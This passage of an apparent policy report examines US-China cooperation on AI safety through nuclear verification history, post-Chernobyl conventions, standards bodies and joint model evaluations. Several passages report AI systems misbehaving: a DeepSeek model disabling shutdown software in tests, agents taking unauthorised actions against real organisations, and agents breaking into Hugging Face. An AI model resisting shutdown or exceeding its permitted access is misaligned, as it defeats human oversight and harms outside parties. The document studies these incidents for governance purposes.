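CORRTEX measures an explosion's yield using a cable that technicians lower into a shaft a few yards from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and electrical pulses sent down the cable return sooner as it gets shorter. Analysts can then calculate how fast the shock spread through the rock, and use that speed to calculate the yield.

The method avoids most of the uncertainty about distant seismic signals, but foreign technicians have to work beside a nuclear device before it explodes. Soviet officials objected that the United States could use this access for spying, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S.-Soviet Pact Calls for Joint Blast Verification System Tests*. They later dropped the objection, but the method's accuracy was still in question.

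The two governments decided to find out by experiment. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* recounts that specialists from American and Soviet weapons laboratories met in Geneva in 1987 to help the diplomats with the dispute. They designed two nuclear explosions, one at each country's test site, that both sides would measure. The US Air Force flew 130,000 pounds of CORRTEX equipment to the Soviet Union, according to a caption in the center's *JVE at Nevada Test Site*.

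The first explosion took place in Nevada on 17 August 1988 and the second near Semipalatinsk on 14 September. According to a White House statement (Reagan Library, 1988), scientists were to measure the yields at each other's sites and then discuss the results. This required each government to show foreign weapons specialists around a secret site, describe the rock and let them learn how powerful its device was. Each government also gave the other the yields of five of its earlier tests, which helped seismologists calibrate their formulas.

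On the day of the second explosion, the White House announced in another statement, held in the Reagan Library, that the experiments had shown CORRTEX to be effective and non-intrusive. It also urged Moscow to accept the method for routine use. Since there had been little time to compare the measurements, the statement is better evidence of the American negotiating position than of the scientific result.

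Still, the experiment's comparison of methods made it possible to agree on a verification protocol and so to ratify the treaty, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Lab-to-Lab*. The treaty entered into force in 1990. Under the protocol, each side could measure the other's larger tests with a cable or with seismometers on the other's territory. The host could fit a device that blocked signals unrelated to the yield, so that the cable did not pick up secrets about the warhead.

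The contribution of the private project of 1986 is harder to judge. Amramina and Pilipenko argue in a Russian history of the project that it got the talks moving by showing that seismic methods worked and that the accusations of Soviet cheating were mistaken. But Mikhail Gorbachev, who had come to power in 1985, wanted limits on testing, and his government approved both the private stations and the official experiment. His policy may therefore explain much of what followed. The project at least gave Soviet officials experience of admitting American scientists before the governments attempted something more sensitive.

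In both cases joint science was part of an arms control effort. The private scientists hoped to win a test ban, and the government scientists were trying to rescue a treaty. The treaty made the scientific task unusually clear, because scientists had to measure explosive yield against a limit of 150 kilotons. The United States and China have not agreed on a comparable limit for AI models. Their scientists could compare measurements of a dangerous ability, but the governments would still have to decide how much of it to allow.

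### The laboratories after the Cold War

The Joint Verification Experiment was also the first chance for scientists from the American and Soviet weapons laboratories to work together, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies. They kept working together after the Soviet Union dissolved. The laboratories' directors visited each other's sites in February 1992, and their staff went on to collaborate on basic research and on securing nuclear material.

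They also practised for future arms control. *Lessons Learned from the First U.S./Russian Federation Joint Tabletop Exercise* describes a week in October 1998 at Snezhinsk, the home of a Russian weapons laboratory. Specialists from both countries acted out an inspection under the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty, which would ban all nuclear explosions. They wanted to see how an inspection team would work and which treaty provisions were ambiguous. The specialists learned how to check compliance with a ban, but a year later the US Senate refused to approve the treaty, and it is still not in force.

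This cooperation depended on Washington fearing theft, Russian laboratories being short of money, and both governments letting weapons scientists travel. These unusual political conditions disappeared as Russia recovered and relations worsened. In late 2014, months after Russia seized Crimea, Moscow told American officials that it would end most of the joint work on securing its nuclear material.

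The 1990s are therefore a poor guide to cooperation with China on AI. China does not need American money to pay its AI researchers, and it is competing for the lead. The 1988 experiment is a closer match, because the two sides were still rivals and each had to offer the other the same access.

### Four areas of research and four risks

Bucknall and colleagues tried to work out which kinds of AI safety research rival states could most safely do together. They considered four areas: verification (checking claims about an AI system or the computers behind it), protocols (written procedures and best practices), infrastructure (shared research equipment and software), and evaluations (tests of what a model can do and how it behaves).

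For each area, they judged four risks. Joint work might advance the most powerful AI everywhere or help the rival more than oneself. It might also expose other national secrets, such as weaknesses in a power grid. A partner might use the work to do deliberate harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software. The table gives their ratings.

| Area | Advances the global frontier | Helps the rival more | Exposes other secrets | Allows deliberate harm |
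|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Verification is well suited to cooperation between rivals because confirming a claim usually reveals less than investigating a system from scratch. If a company states which data it used to train a model, a verifier only has to confirm or refute that statement, whereas an evaluator trying to discover the data might learn much more. Rivals can also agree beforehand to check only facts they are willing to disclose, such as the amount of computing power used in a training run.

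Some verification is more intrusive. An inspector who counts chips in a data centre may also see its security systems, and engineers who build a checking device into a chip may need to know how the chip works. One side could also hide a flaw in the verification tools that would let it fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing these tools in public and paying outsiders to find flaws.

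**Protocols** have the lowest ratings because they mostly put existing knowledge into an agreed form, and writing them doesn't require access to a rival's model. One of the paper's examples is a common definition of an "AI incident", with rules on how serious an event must be to report and who receives the report. The US-China incident channel lacks such a definition and rules. The main danger is political, since governments and companies also use standards to promote their own interests.

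Sharing **infrastructure** is riskier because it has so many uses. A computing cluster shared for safety experiments could also be used to train a more powerful model. Bucknall and colleagues see one offsetting advantage, which is that partners on a shared system are more likely to notice if one of them does this.

**Evaluations** involve work close to the secrets each side wants to protect. Testers look for ways to draw out a model's best performance. Telling a model to "think step by step" began as one such technique, and some developers have since built it into their products. Joint testing may also require one side to give the other special access to a model, although Bucknall and colleagues think the chance of serious harm going completely undetected is low.

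The ratings are researchers' judgements, without a numerical scale, and the comparison between areas is not quite even. Protocols get low ratings partly because rivals could leave out anything that touches on national security. Rivals could limit evaluations in the same way, for example by testing whether a model invents facts and leaving out weapons and cyberattacks, but the paper rates evaluations partly on their most sensitive uses. Some of the gap between the two areas therefore comes from how the paper defines them.

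Bucknall and colleagues also say they did not investigate the benefits of cooperation in each area. Of the terms in the previous section's inequality, they estimate the risk of sharing but not the harm it would avoid. This omission matters because the safest subjects may also be the least useful. They say that methods of mathematically proving that software behaves as specified are severely underdeveloped for language models. Methods of verifying computing power are also at an early stage. Two governments could work together on these methods for years at little risk and still have none they could rely on.

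Even so, it makes sense to start work on verification early. A government is more likely to trust a checking method that its own scientists helped design, and developing one may take longer than negotiating the text of an agreement. The Joint Verification Experiment took place 14 years after the signing of the treaty it was meant to save.

### What joint papers can and cannot show

Universities already provide a good deal of contact between American and Chinese researchers. Bucknall and colleagues looked at AI safety papers by researchers at American organisations and recorded the countries of any foreign co-authors, using the Country Activity Tracker, a database run by Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory. China was the most common partner, but most of the papers had no foreign co-author.

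A paper with authors from several foreign countries counts once for each of them. A paper by Americans, Chinese and Britons, for example, adds to the figures for both China and Britain, so readers cannot add the percentages together. A paper with one Chinese author and ten Americans counts as much for China as one with equal numbers from each country.

The count stops at 2022 because the data for 2023 and 2024 were incomplete, so it cannot show whether the disputes over chips and model access in 2025 and 2026 have reduced joint work. It also doesn't measure how useful the papers were. "AI safety" can cover anything from an image classifier that misreads a road sign to a model that resists being shut down, and only some of this is relevant to dangers that cross borders. The count also goes by organisation, not nationality, so a Chinese citizen working at an American university counts as American.

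Company research is partly invisible too, since developers do not publish everything. In a well-known example of cross-border industrial research, a team at Microsoft's research centre in Beijing introduced deep residual networks in 2015. The design made it practical to train much larger neural networks and so advanced AI everywhere, a gain that a count of safety papers would not capture. Bucknall and colleagues cite it as an example of American investment that also helped China's AI industry.

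Academics who work with a rival country usually have to check their partners against sanctions lists and consider whether the research has military uses. Bucknall and colleagues point out that few of these checks deal with the technology itself. A university might approve a co-author with no military links without asking whether the project would reveal a better way to train models.

### Governments that test together

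Government institutes can examine models that university researchers cannot, sometimes before release. In November 2024 nine countries and the European Union launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. The members included the United States, Britain, Japan and Singapore. China was not a member and does not appear to have joined since.

The network prepared a pilot exercise for its first meeting. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led tests of Llama 3.1, an open model from the US company Meta. The tests covered academic knowledge, invented answers and performance in several languages. The institutes wanted to learn why different testers get different results from the same model. Bucknall and colleagues note that the institutes used two existing software platforms, Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot. Both are available to anyone, so Chinese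 testers could use them too.

Members later renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) says they met in Seoul in July 2026 to continue work on best practice in evaluation. The new name would suit a technical exchange with China, but most members are American allies and partners, who already share intelligence or military technology in other fields. Their experience shows that institutes can compare methods across borders, but it is weaker evidence that rivals would do so.

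Exclusion does not fully explain China's position, since China had no single government institute when the network began. In February 2025 several Chinese organisations formed the China AI Safety and Development Association, which presents itself to foreigners as China's counterpart to the institutes. An American institute seeking a Chinese partner would have to find out whether the association could speak for the government or obtain a company's cooperation.

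Joint tests can also go wrong by accident. UK AISI disclosed that during one of its own routine cyber tests, AI agents took sustained and unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The fourth risk in Bucknall and colleagues' framework concerns partners with bad intentions, but an accidental escape during a US-China test could also look deliberate. The testers would therefore need to agree beforehand on how to contain the agents and whom to call if containment failed.

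### Testing a rival's model without the rival

The United States already tests Chinese models, but alone or with allies. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), does this testing. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) describes a typical case. DeepSeek had published the model's weights, so CAISI could run the model on cloud computers without the company's permission.

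CAISI used nine sets of tasks in five fields: cyber skills, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It then estimated each model's ability with a method from school examinations, which treats the models as students and the tasks as questions:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*θ* − *δ*))

The chance that a model solves a task depends on the model's ability and the task's difficulty, and is one half when the two are equal. CAISI converted the abilities to a scale on which every 200 points triples the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored about 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task were roughly 12 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek's model would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 per cent of the time.

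CAISI concluded that the Chinese model was about eight months behind the American frontier, while DeepSeek's own results suggested a gap of about two months. The difference seems to come largely from the choice of tests. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's result on one well-known science test, which suggests that it ran the model properly. The model also did well on the mathematics tests but fell far behind on several tests that DeepSeek had not reported. On CAISI's own private set of software tasks, the model scored 44 per cent, against 78 per cent for GPT-5.5.

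CAISI had good reason to keep these tasks private, but DeepSeek therefore cannot check the result. CAISI committed to its tests before seeing the scores, which reduces the risk that it chose them to make China look weak. A Chinese official could still distrust a rival government's secret test, and American officials could object that DeepSeek chose the tests in its own report.

In July 2026 the American and British institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI had released a week earlier (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). In one test, the model was given a known software flaw and had to build a working attack. Shen (2026) reported in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that the model scored 32.2 per cent overall, against an average of 76.2 per cent for leading American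 models that the institutes did not name.

American testers also ask questions that a Chinese partner would be unlikely to accept. NIST found that an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, was highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. Bucknall and colleagues suggest false and biased content as a safer subject for joint tests than cyberattacks, because it involves fewer secrets. This subject may be harder for the United States and China, since the two governments disagree about which answers are biased.

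The published results serve American policy as well as safety. In a summary of tests on earlier DeepSeek models, NIST warned that the models' security flaws and censorship might pose risks to US national security. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) went further in November, warning that Chinese models can behave differently from American ones in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect, and calling for an American alternative to Chinese open models. Chinese developers who expect test results to support such campaigns have little reason to help the testers.

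Developers could give testers help that downloaded weights do not provide. A tester with only the weights can study a model's inner workings, but usually cannot see its training data or earlier versions and can begin only after release. A cooperating developer can share the model earlier, explain strange behaviour and fix flaws before release.

Even Chinese testers often lack such help. In October 2026 Fangcun AI, a safety group in Beijing, tested a new DeepSeek model through the interface the company offers any customer, according to Geo News' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026). The model disabled software meant to shut it down in 39 per cent of tests after being warned that shutdown was imminent. When Fangcun explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, the figure fell to 2 per cent. The group cautioned that the model often seemed to recognise that it was being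 tested. DeepSeek could have helped explain why the instruction made such a difference, but it gave the group no special access.

Chinese institutes cannot test American models as thoroughly as CAISI can test DeepSeek's, because most of the strongest American models are closed and their developers restrict access from China. The United States can already examine most of the leading Chinese models, so it loses little by waiting. China would gain more from joint testing, which is one reason for American officials to be wary of it.

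### What a first joint test could look like

The political outlook for a joint US-China test is poor. Bessent's planned exchange of testing practices would let each side describe its methods without running a test together. Trump said in September that he would "rather not integrate", according to the Jamaica Gleaner's *China, US agree to establish AI safety channel* (2026), so his reluctance to share America's lead seems to extend to joint work. Experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* did not expect the two governments to discuss technological cooperation. One of them, Chris McGuire, thought the limited results of the September summit might already be close to the most the relationship could support.

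Within these limits, the two sides could still run a modest test on an open model, preferably from a third country, using published questions on a subject such as invented answers. Each side would run the test on its own computers, and they would then exchange scores and settings. If the results differed, the testers could change one setting at a time until they found the reason. Neither side would learn anything about the other's unreleased models, and the testers would have a common measurement to refer to in later disputes. The allied institutes did much the same with Llama in 2024, and the test would also resemble the 1988 comparison of instruments.

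Such a test would not cover the closed models that worry governments most. The tester would want to hide its questions from the developer, and the developer would want to hide its model from the tester. Bucknall and colleagues cite early trials of secure computing environments that keep the test data private. Like the signal-blocking device used in nuclear tests, these environments could release a result and withhold everything else. But both governments would first have to trust the environment, and they could start by designing it and trying to break its security together.

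## Common standards and safety frameworks

Rivals can also reduce a danger by following the same written standards in their own laboratories. Bucknall and colleagues rated shared protocols the least risky area for joint research, but protocols improve safety only if developers follow them. The nuclear power industry faced this problem after the Chernobyl accident of 1986. Governments and operators responded mainly with reporting requirements and peer review, and gave no international inspector the power to close a reactor.

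### What governments and operators agreed after Chernobyl

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government did not warn neighbouring countries. Two days later, radiation alarms went off at Forsmark, a Swedish nuclear plant about 1,100 kilometres away, and Swedish scientists worked out that the source was probably in the Soviet Union. That evening, the Soviet news agency published a few sentences acknowledging an accident.

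In September 1986 member states of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) adopted two conventions in Vienna. One of them, the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, requires a country to immediately notify any state that may be affected by a radioactive release. The country must give the time, place and nature of the accident, then supply the weather data and radiation readings that others need to protect people. Each party to the convention also names a contact point that can receive messages at any hour.

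Under the Convention on Assistance, a country can ask others for help after an accident. The countries asked must quickly say whether they can help and on what terms, but they do not have to send anything.

Neither convention created inspectors. The main risk for a government that stays silent about an accident is that its neighbours can detect radioactive particles in the air. Even then, the government may not admit the accident. In 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium, which scientists traced to the southern Urals, but Russia denied that there had been an accident.

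There had been warnings before Chernobyl. A Soviet reactor of the same type partly melted near Leningrad in 1975. In 1983, tests in Lithuania showed that inserting the control rods could briefly raise the reactor's power, a flaw that contributed to the Chernobyl explosion. Soviet secrecy kept such information from many of the reactors' operators and left foreign governments little chance of learning it. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in the United States in 1979, the IAEA drew up voluntary guidelines on reporting releases that might cross borders, but governments saw no urgent need for binding rules.

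Chernobyl showed that an accident in one country's reactor could harm other countries. It also embarrassed the Soviet government, and in May Mikhail Gorbachev called for an international system of prompt warning. The accident created the political will for the two conventions, and experts drafted them in only about four weeks because they could draw on existing IAEA guidelines. Those guidelines had seemed unimportant a year earlier, but they already contained much of what the conventions needed.

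In May 1989, nuclear operators from both sides of the Cold War met in Moscow and founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO). Its members, which ran the reactors themselves and were not governments, agreed to tell each other about incidents and to accept visits from each other's staff. American utilities had created a similar body within months of the Three Mile Island accident, and WANO adopted its main method, the peer review.

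In a peer review, experienced staff from other operators spend two or three weeks at a plant. They watch people work, interview them and compare what they find with WANO's performance objectives. They report weaknesses to the plant's managers in confidence. Confidentiality makes staff more willing to discuss mistakes, but the public cannot tell whether the operator has corrected them.

WANO cannot fine anyone or shut down a reactor, so it relies on managers' reluctance to look careless in front of other operators and their fear that another accident would damage the whole industry. Italy gave up nuclear power after the Chernobyl accident, although it did not use that type of reactor.

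Peer reviews could still miss dangers outside their scope. Before the 2011 Fukushima accident, WANO looked mainly at how staff ran a plant and much less at whether its design could withstand an extreme event. It later added emergency preparedness and some aspects of design to its reviews.

Governments agreed on general nuclear safety rules only in 1994, in the Convention on Nuclear Safety. By then the Soviet Union had collapsed, and Western governments were worried about the Soviet-designed reactors still running in Eastern Europe. Members must separate their nuclear regulator from the bodies that promote nuclear power, and must improve unsafe plants or plan to close those they cannot improve. Every three years each government reports on its own plants, and the others send written questions and discuss the report in Vienna.

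| Agreement | What members took on | Who checked |
|---|---|---|
| Early notification convention (1986) | Warning countries that a release might affect | No inspectors, but neighbours could detect radiation |
| Assistance convention (1986) | Answering requests for help promptly | No inspectors |
| WANO (1989) | Sharing experience and accepting reviews | Staff from other operators, in confidence |
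| Convention on Nuclear Safety (1994) | Keeping an independent regulator and dealing with unsafe plants | Other governments, using each country's own report |

The convention has no penalties for a bad report. Stronger pressure came from the European Union, which made Lithuania, Slovakia and Bulgaria promise to close their most worrying reactors as a condition of membership. Joining the EU gave those governments a much stronger reason to comply than the approval of other nuclear regulators did.

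The AI incidents of 2026 have so far led to changes closer to those that followed Three Mile Island than to those that followed Chernobyl. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the main changes were in American companies. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI promised the outside evaluators Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire "deep access" to its internal models and systems. The United States and China agreed on an incident channel but published no binding duty to report.

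It may also be harder to catch a government hiding an AI accident. The victim of an intrusion may notice it, but when a model deceives its developers inside a laboratory, a neighbouring country has nothing to measure.

### How countries write an AI standard

The main international committee for AI standards is ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) created it in 2017. Both the United States and China take part. The American National Standards Institute, a private body, runs the secretariat. The committee first met in Beijing in 2018, under a chair who then worked for the Chinese company Huawei.

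If Chinese experts wanted a standard test of whether an AI agent stops when told to, China's standards agency would send the committee a proposal, and the committee's active member countries would vote on it. Work would begin only if two-thirds of those voting approved and at least five countries named experts to help, so China could not start it alone.

The experts then write a draft in a working group. They are supposed to contribute their own expertise, not their government's position, but many work for companies that have an interest in the result. They would have to decide, for example, whether an agent told to stop has obeyed if it finishes its current step first. National bodies comment on the draft, and the group answers the comments and revises the text. The group aims for consensus, which ISO defines as the absence of sustained opposition on important points rather than unanimity.

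A revised draft goes to a ballot of national bodies. It passes if two-thirds of the active members who vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Abstentions do not count. If 32 countries vote, nine votes against can stop the draft. The United States and China each have one vote, so neither can impose or block a standard alone.

Once a standard is published, each national body may copy it, change it or ignore it. China has adopted the committee's best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, as a recommended national standard, which companies may choose not to follow. China also has mandatory national standards.

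An international standard often takes about three years to complete, and developers may release several generations of AI models in that time. A set of test questions could be useless by the time countries vote on it. Definitions and instructions for reporting results would stay useful longer.

The committee's published work covers general subjects such as terminology, data quality, bias, robustness and risk management. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, requires an organisation to have an AI policy, people responsible for carrying it out, risk assessments and internal audits. Outside auditors can certify that it has them. But the organisation largely decides for itself how much risk is acceptable, so a certified company could still release a model that helps someone make a weapon.

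ISO/IEC TS 8200, a technical specification from 2024, comes closest to addressing loss of control. It covers how designers can make an automated AI system controllable, so that a person can observe it, intervene and take over. It includes no test for whether a frontier model would hide its behaviour or resist shutdown. Neither document limits the help a model may give with biological or chemical weapons.

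Voluntary standards can gain legal weight. California's frontier AI law took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish how they incorporate national and international standards, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). A better international test could therefore influence American companies without a new treaty.

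China has started drafting a mandatory national standard for the safety of AI agents, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Brian Tse, founder of the research group Concordia AI, said it would be the first of its kind in the world. If China later proposed parts of it internationally, American experts could challenge the wording before other countries adopted it.

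### Do states use standards for advantage?

China and the United States have both given other countries reasons for suspicion. In 2003 China announced that wireless devices sold there would have to use its own security standard, WAPI. Foreign manufacturers would have had to get the encryption technology through selected Chinese companies. China postponed the requirement in 2004 under American pressure. It then sought international approval for WAPI, but in 2006 the national bodies of ISO and IEC rejected it in favour of a rival design from a US-based engineering association.

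The American case concerned spying. In 2005 ISO and IEC published a standard containing Dual EC, a method promoted by the US National Security Agency (NSA) for generating the random numbers that encryption needs. Cryptographers later showed that whoever chose certain values in the method could predict its output and read encrypted messages. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 strengthened the suspicion that the NSA had planned this. When the agency proposed two new encryption methods, experts from several countries, including American allies, opposed them, and ISO dropped them in 2018.

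These cases are unusual among the more than 3,000 standards that the joint ISO and IEC committee on information technology has produced. Most of its work deals with matters such as file formats and vocabulary, where companies benefit from agreeing. There may be more abuse than these cases show, because Dual EC passed the ballot and its flaw was clear only to specialists. But WAPI failed, and the NSA's later proposals failed after experts had become more suspicious. Open drafts and one vote per country make it hard for a single government to get its way, though they do not guarantee that anyone will spot a hidden weakness.

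An AI safety standard could favour one country even if it had no hidden flaw. If it required developers to be able to withdraw a dangerous model, companies that keep their models on their own servers could comply easily, but developers that publish model weights, including most leading Chinese companies, could not. Americans might see the requirement as a sensible precaution while Chinese experts might see it as a trade barrier, and both could be partly right.

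CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* quotes a September 2026 editorial in the state-run China Daily, which responded to American AI executives' calls to moderate development by writing that "a global AI-safety framework that excludes China is not quite global". The complaint serves Beijing's interests, but Chinese developers would have little reason to follow standards that American companies write among themselves.

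Washington has usually preferred to compete inside international standards bodies. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) describes how Trump's first administration gave NIST the task of competing with China in these bodies. Biden's administration then created exemptions so that American companies could work with restricted Chinese companies on standards. If Americans had stayed away, others would have drafted the standards.

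Supporters of common AI standards often compare them to mobile phone protocols. The entrepreneur Nand Mulchandani told Zhu (2026), in *Calls grow for cooperation on AI safety guardrails*, that shared protocols let a phone work abroad. However, a phone must follow the protocol to connect, while a model may work perfectly well without meeting a safety standard. Aviation is a closer comparison. *America and China Can Make AI Safer* notes that Boeing and Airbus compete while following shared safety standards. But aviation authorities can ground unsafe aircraft, and few governments have comparable powers over AI models.

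### What American and Chinese documents have in common

Siddiqui and colleagues tried to find out how much China and the United States already agree on. In April 2024 they collected 44 documents, 30 from China and 14 from the United States, including laws, government standards, company papers and two proposals for a Chinese AI law. They left out international declarations because they wanted to know what each country told its own public and companies.

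Researchers fluent in both languages read the documents line by line and marked 430 passages on AI risks or ways of governing AI, using categories adapted from a Georgetown University list. They called the overlap on a subject strong if most or all of the material agreed, moderate if there were also important differences, and weak if most of it differed.

| Overlap | Risks | Measures |
|---|---|---|
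| Strong | Too little information for users; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; consulting companies, experts and the public |
| Moderate | Failure in unusual conditions; bias; models that are hard to explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Evaluations; adversarial testing; outside audits; licensing or registration; watermarks |
| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; limits on data or computing power; liability; pilot projects |

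The measures with strong overlap are also the easiest for a government to adopt. Almost any state can support consulting experts. Siddiqui and colleagues found little agreement on liability or on limits to computing power, which would impose costs on particular companies.

Rules in the same category can also have different purposes. "Licensing or registration" covered a 2023 American order that made developers report models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, as well as the Chinese requirement to register algorithms that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. American officials wanted to know about unusually powerful models, while Chinese officials wanted to know about systems with a large influence on the public, so a developer could fall under one rule and not the other.

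Two authors graded each subject separately, then discussed any differences until they agreed. They did not report how often their initial grades matched, so it is hard to tell how much the grades depend on individual judgement.

Some of the comparison is between the American government and Chinese companies. Nine executive branch documents supplied 161 of the 189 American passages, or 85 per cent, while companies supplied 115 of the 241 Chinese passages, almost half. The most important American source was Biden's 2023 executive order, which is no longer in force.

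Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge that documents may not show how officials carry out a policy, and that areas of common ground may not be those where talks would be most valuable. They suggest that standards bodies discuss reliability, robustness and adversarial testing only as they relate to the safety of commercial products, while governments separately discuss tests for dangerous capabilities. Standards experts could then continue their work if the government talks stalled, but the most serious risks would be kept out of the bodies with expertise in writing standards.

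### Weapons misuse in current rules

Governments and companies in both countries now warn that AI could help people make biological or chemical weapons. They disagree more about what a developer must measure and when it must stop.

China's main document is its AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee writes under the guidance of the internet regulator. The September 2025 version lists weapons misuse as a risk and, according to *America and China Can Make AI Safer*, warns that open models make misuse easier to spread. The framework recommends ways to handle these risks but is not law, and it does not set a threshold for how much help with a weapon would make a model too dangerous to release.

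China does have exact thresholds for other content. Under a technical standard from February 2024, a developer of a public chatbot must keep at least 2,000 test questions. In a sample of answers, at least 90 per cent must be free of the listed problems, which range from threats to state power to discrimination. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions on a separate list of those it should decline. Regulators consider such tests when deciding whether to approve a service. They could use the same testing method for weapons risks, but would need different questions.

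An early version of this standard mentioned chemical and biological weapons, but Siddiqui and colleagues found that a later draft left them out. They also describe a Chinese think tank's test that classified hazardous chemicals as illegal content, alongside gambling and pornography. The 2023 American order addressed how much more help a model gave than a person could already get from the internet.

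These approaches can lead to opposite results. A model that repeats a dangerous fact from a textbook might fail a test for forbidden content, even though it adds nothing to what an attacker could already find. Another model might pass that test but still increase the danger by helping a novice correct mistakes in an experiment.

Some Chinese researchers already use thresholds closer to the American approach. For its tests of 18 models, the Shanghai AI Lab defined "yellow lines", which are early warnings, and "red lines", which mark an intolerable risk. A developer would add safeguards and limit release if its model crossed a yellow line, and would suspend development or deployment if it crossed a red line. The lab found no model over a red line, but could not rule out that most had crossed the yellow line for biological and chemical risks. The lab can recommend that a company stop, but cannot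 force it to.

The red lines resemble the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies made in Seoul in May 2024. Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework and set thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable. It also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. The sixteen initial signatories included the Chinese company Zhipu, now called Z.ai, but China did not join the governments' statement at the same summit.

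Each company sets its own threshold under the Seoul commitments, and no outside body checks compliance, so two companies could make the same promise and release very different models. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) covers published frameworks from 12 companies, none of them Chinese.

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed separate safety commitments through a national industry alliance. They promised to have safety teams, test their models for weaknesses, protect data and be more open about their precautions. These commitments overlap substantially with the Seoul commitments, but they do not include the promise to set thresholds for severe risks and stop if a company cannot stay below them.

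American federal policy in late 2026 also relies on voluntary measures. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), an executive order that Trump signed in June, gives the NSA director the final decision on whether a model's cyber capabilities make it a "covered frontier model". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to selected partners. The order expressly rules out using this process to create compulsory licences.

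The threshold concerns cyber capabilities, so the order sets no limit for biological weapons. Whether a model meets the threshold depends on a classified test. Officials agreed on a fuller framework with leading companies in August but decided not to publish it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reported that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose national security risks. A person familiar with the briefing told her that officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". Open models appeared to fall outside the framework.

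The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the June order for letting the NSA both set the standard and decide whether a model meets it, without outside experts to catch errors. Secrecy protects the test questions but prevents a common standard, because Chinese officials cannot adopt or dispute a threshold they have never seen.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026 covers more risks. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) reports that six American companies signed it voluntarily. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes a single page of commitments. The companies will monitor their models for dangers including cyber, biological and chemical threats, and have an internal team and an outside auditor check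 that the controls work. An independent committee of the board will oversee this work.

The accord does not name a common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The signatories will meet regularly to develop standards, much as American nuclear operators did after Three Mile Island. On 3 December the White House announced that the companies are to hire auditors by the end of the year and have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). It is too early to tell how demanding those standards will be.

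California has the strongest enforcement of the American measures described here. Its law counts expert-level help with biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons as a catastrophic risk if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than a billion dollars in damage. Large developers must publish how they assess and reduce such risks. The maximum penalty is one million dollars per violation, according to National Law Review. Companies still choose their own methods and thresholds, so the state can punish them more easily for making false statements than for testing poorly.

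### Loss of control in current rules

Chinese officials have become more specific about loss of control. The first version of their framework, from September 2024, said that future AI might obtain resources by itself, copy itself and compete with humans for control. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* explains that the 2025 version added that a sudden leap in intelligence might come first. The 2025 version also made "trusted application, preventing loss of control" a principle of governance.

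The National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity published the third version, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), on 14 September 2026, according to Xinhua's official notice, *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). In the preface, the committee warns that AI already shows signs of improving itself at an accelerating rate, and asks whether the speed and direction of this progress could exceed people's ability to predict and control it. The new version also has an appendix on managing the risks of agents.

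American companies describe some of the same dangers in their safety frameworks, but the federal measures are narrower. The June order does not set a threshold for autonomy or deception. Under the accord, companies will try to keep models from hacking or gaining unintended access to technical systems. This commitment covers the failures of 2026 more directly than it covers a distant scenario of AI seeking power, but it lets each company decide what level of control is good enough.

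The two countries' published rules use similar language about loss of control and differ on measurement and penalties.

| Rule or commitment | What it asks for on loss of control | Who sets the threshold | What happens after a failure |
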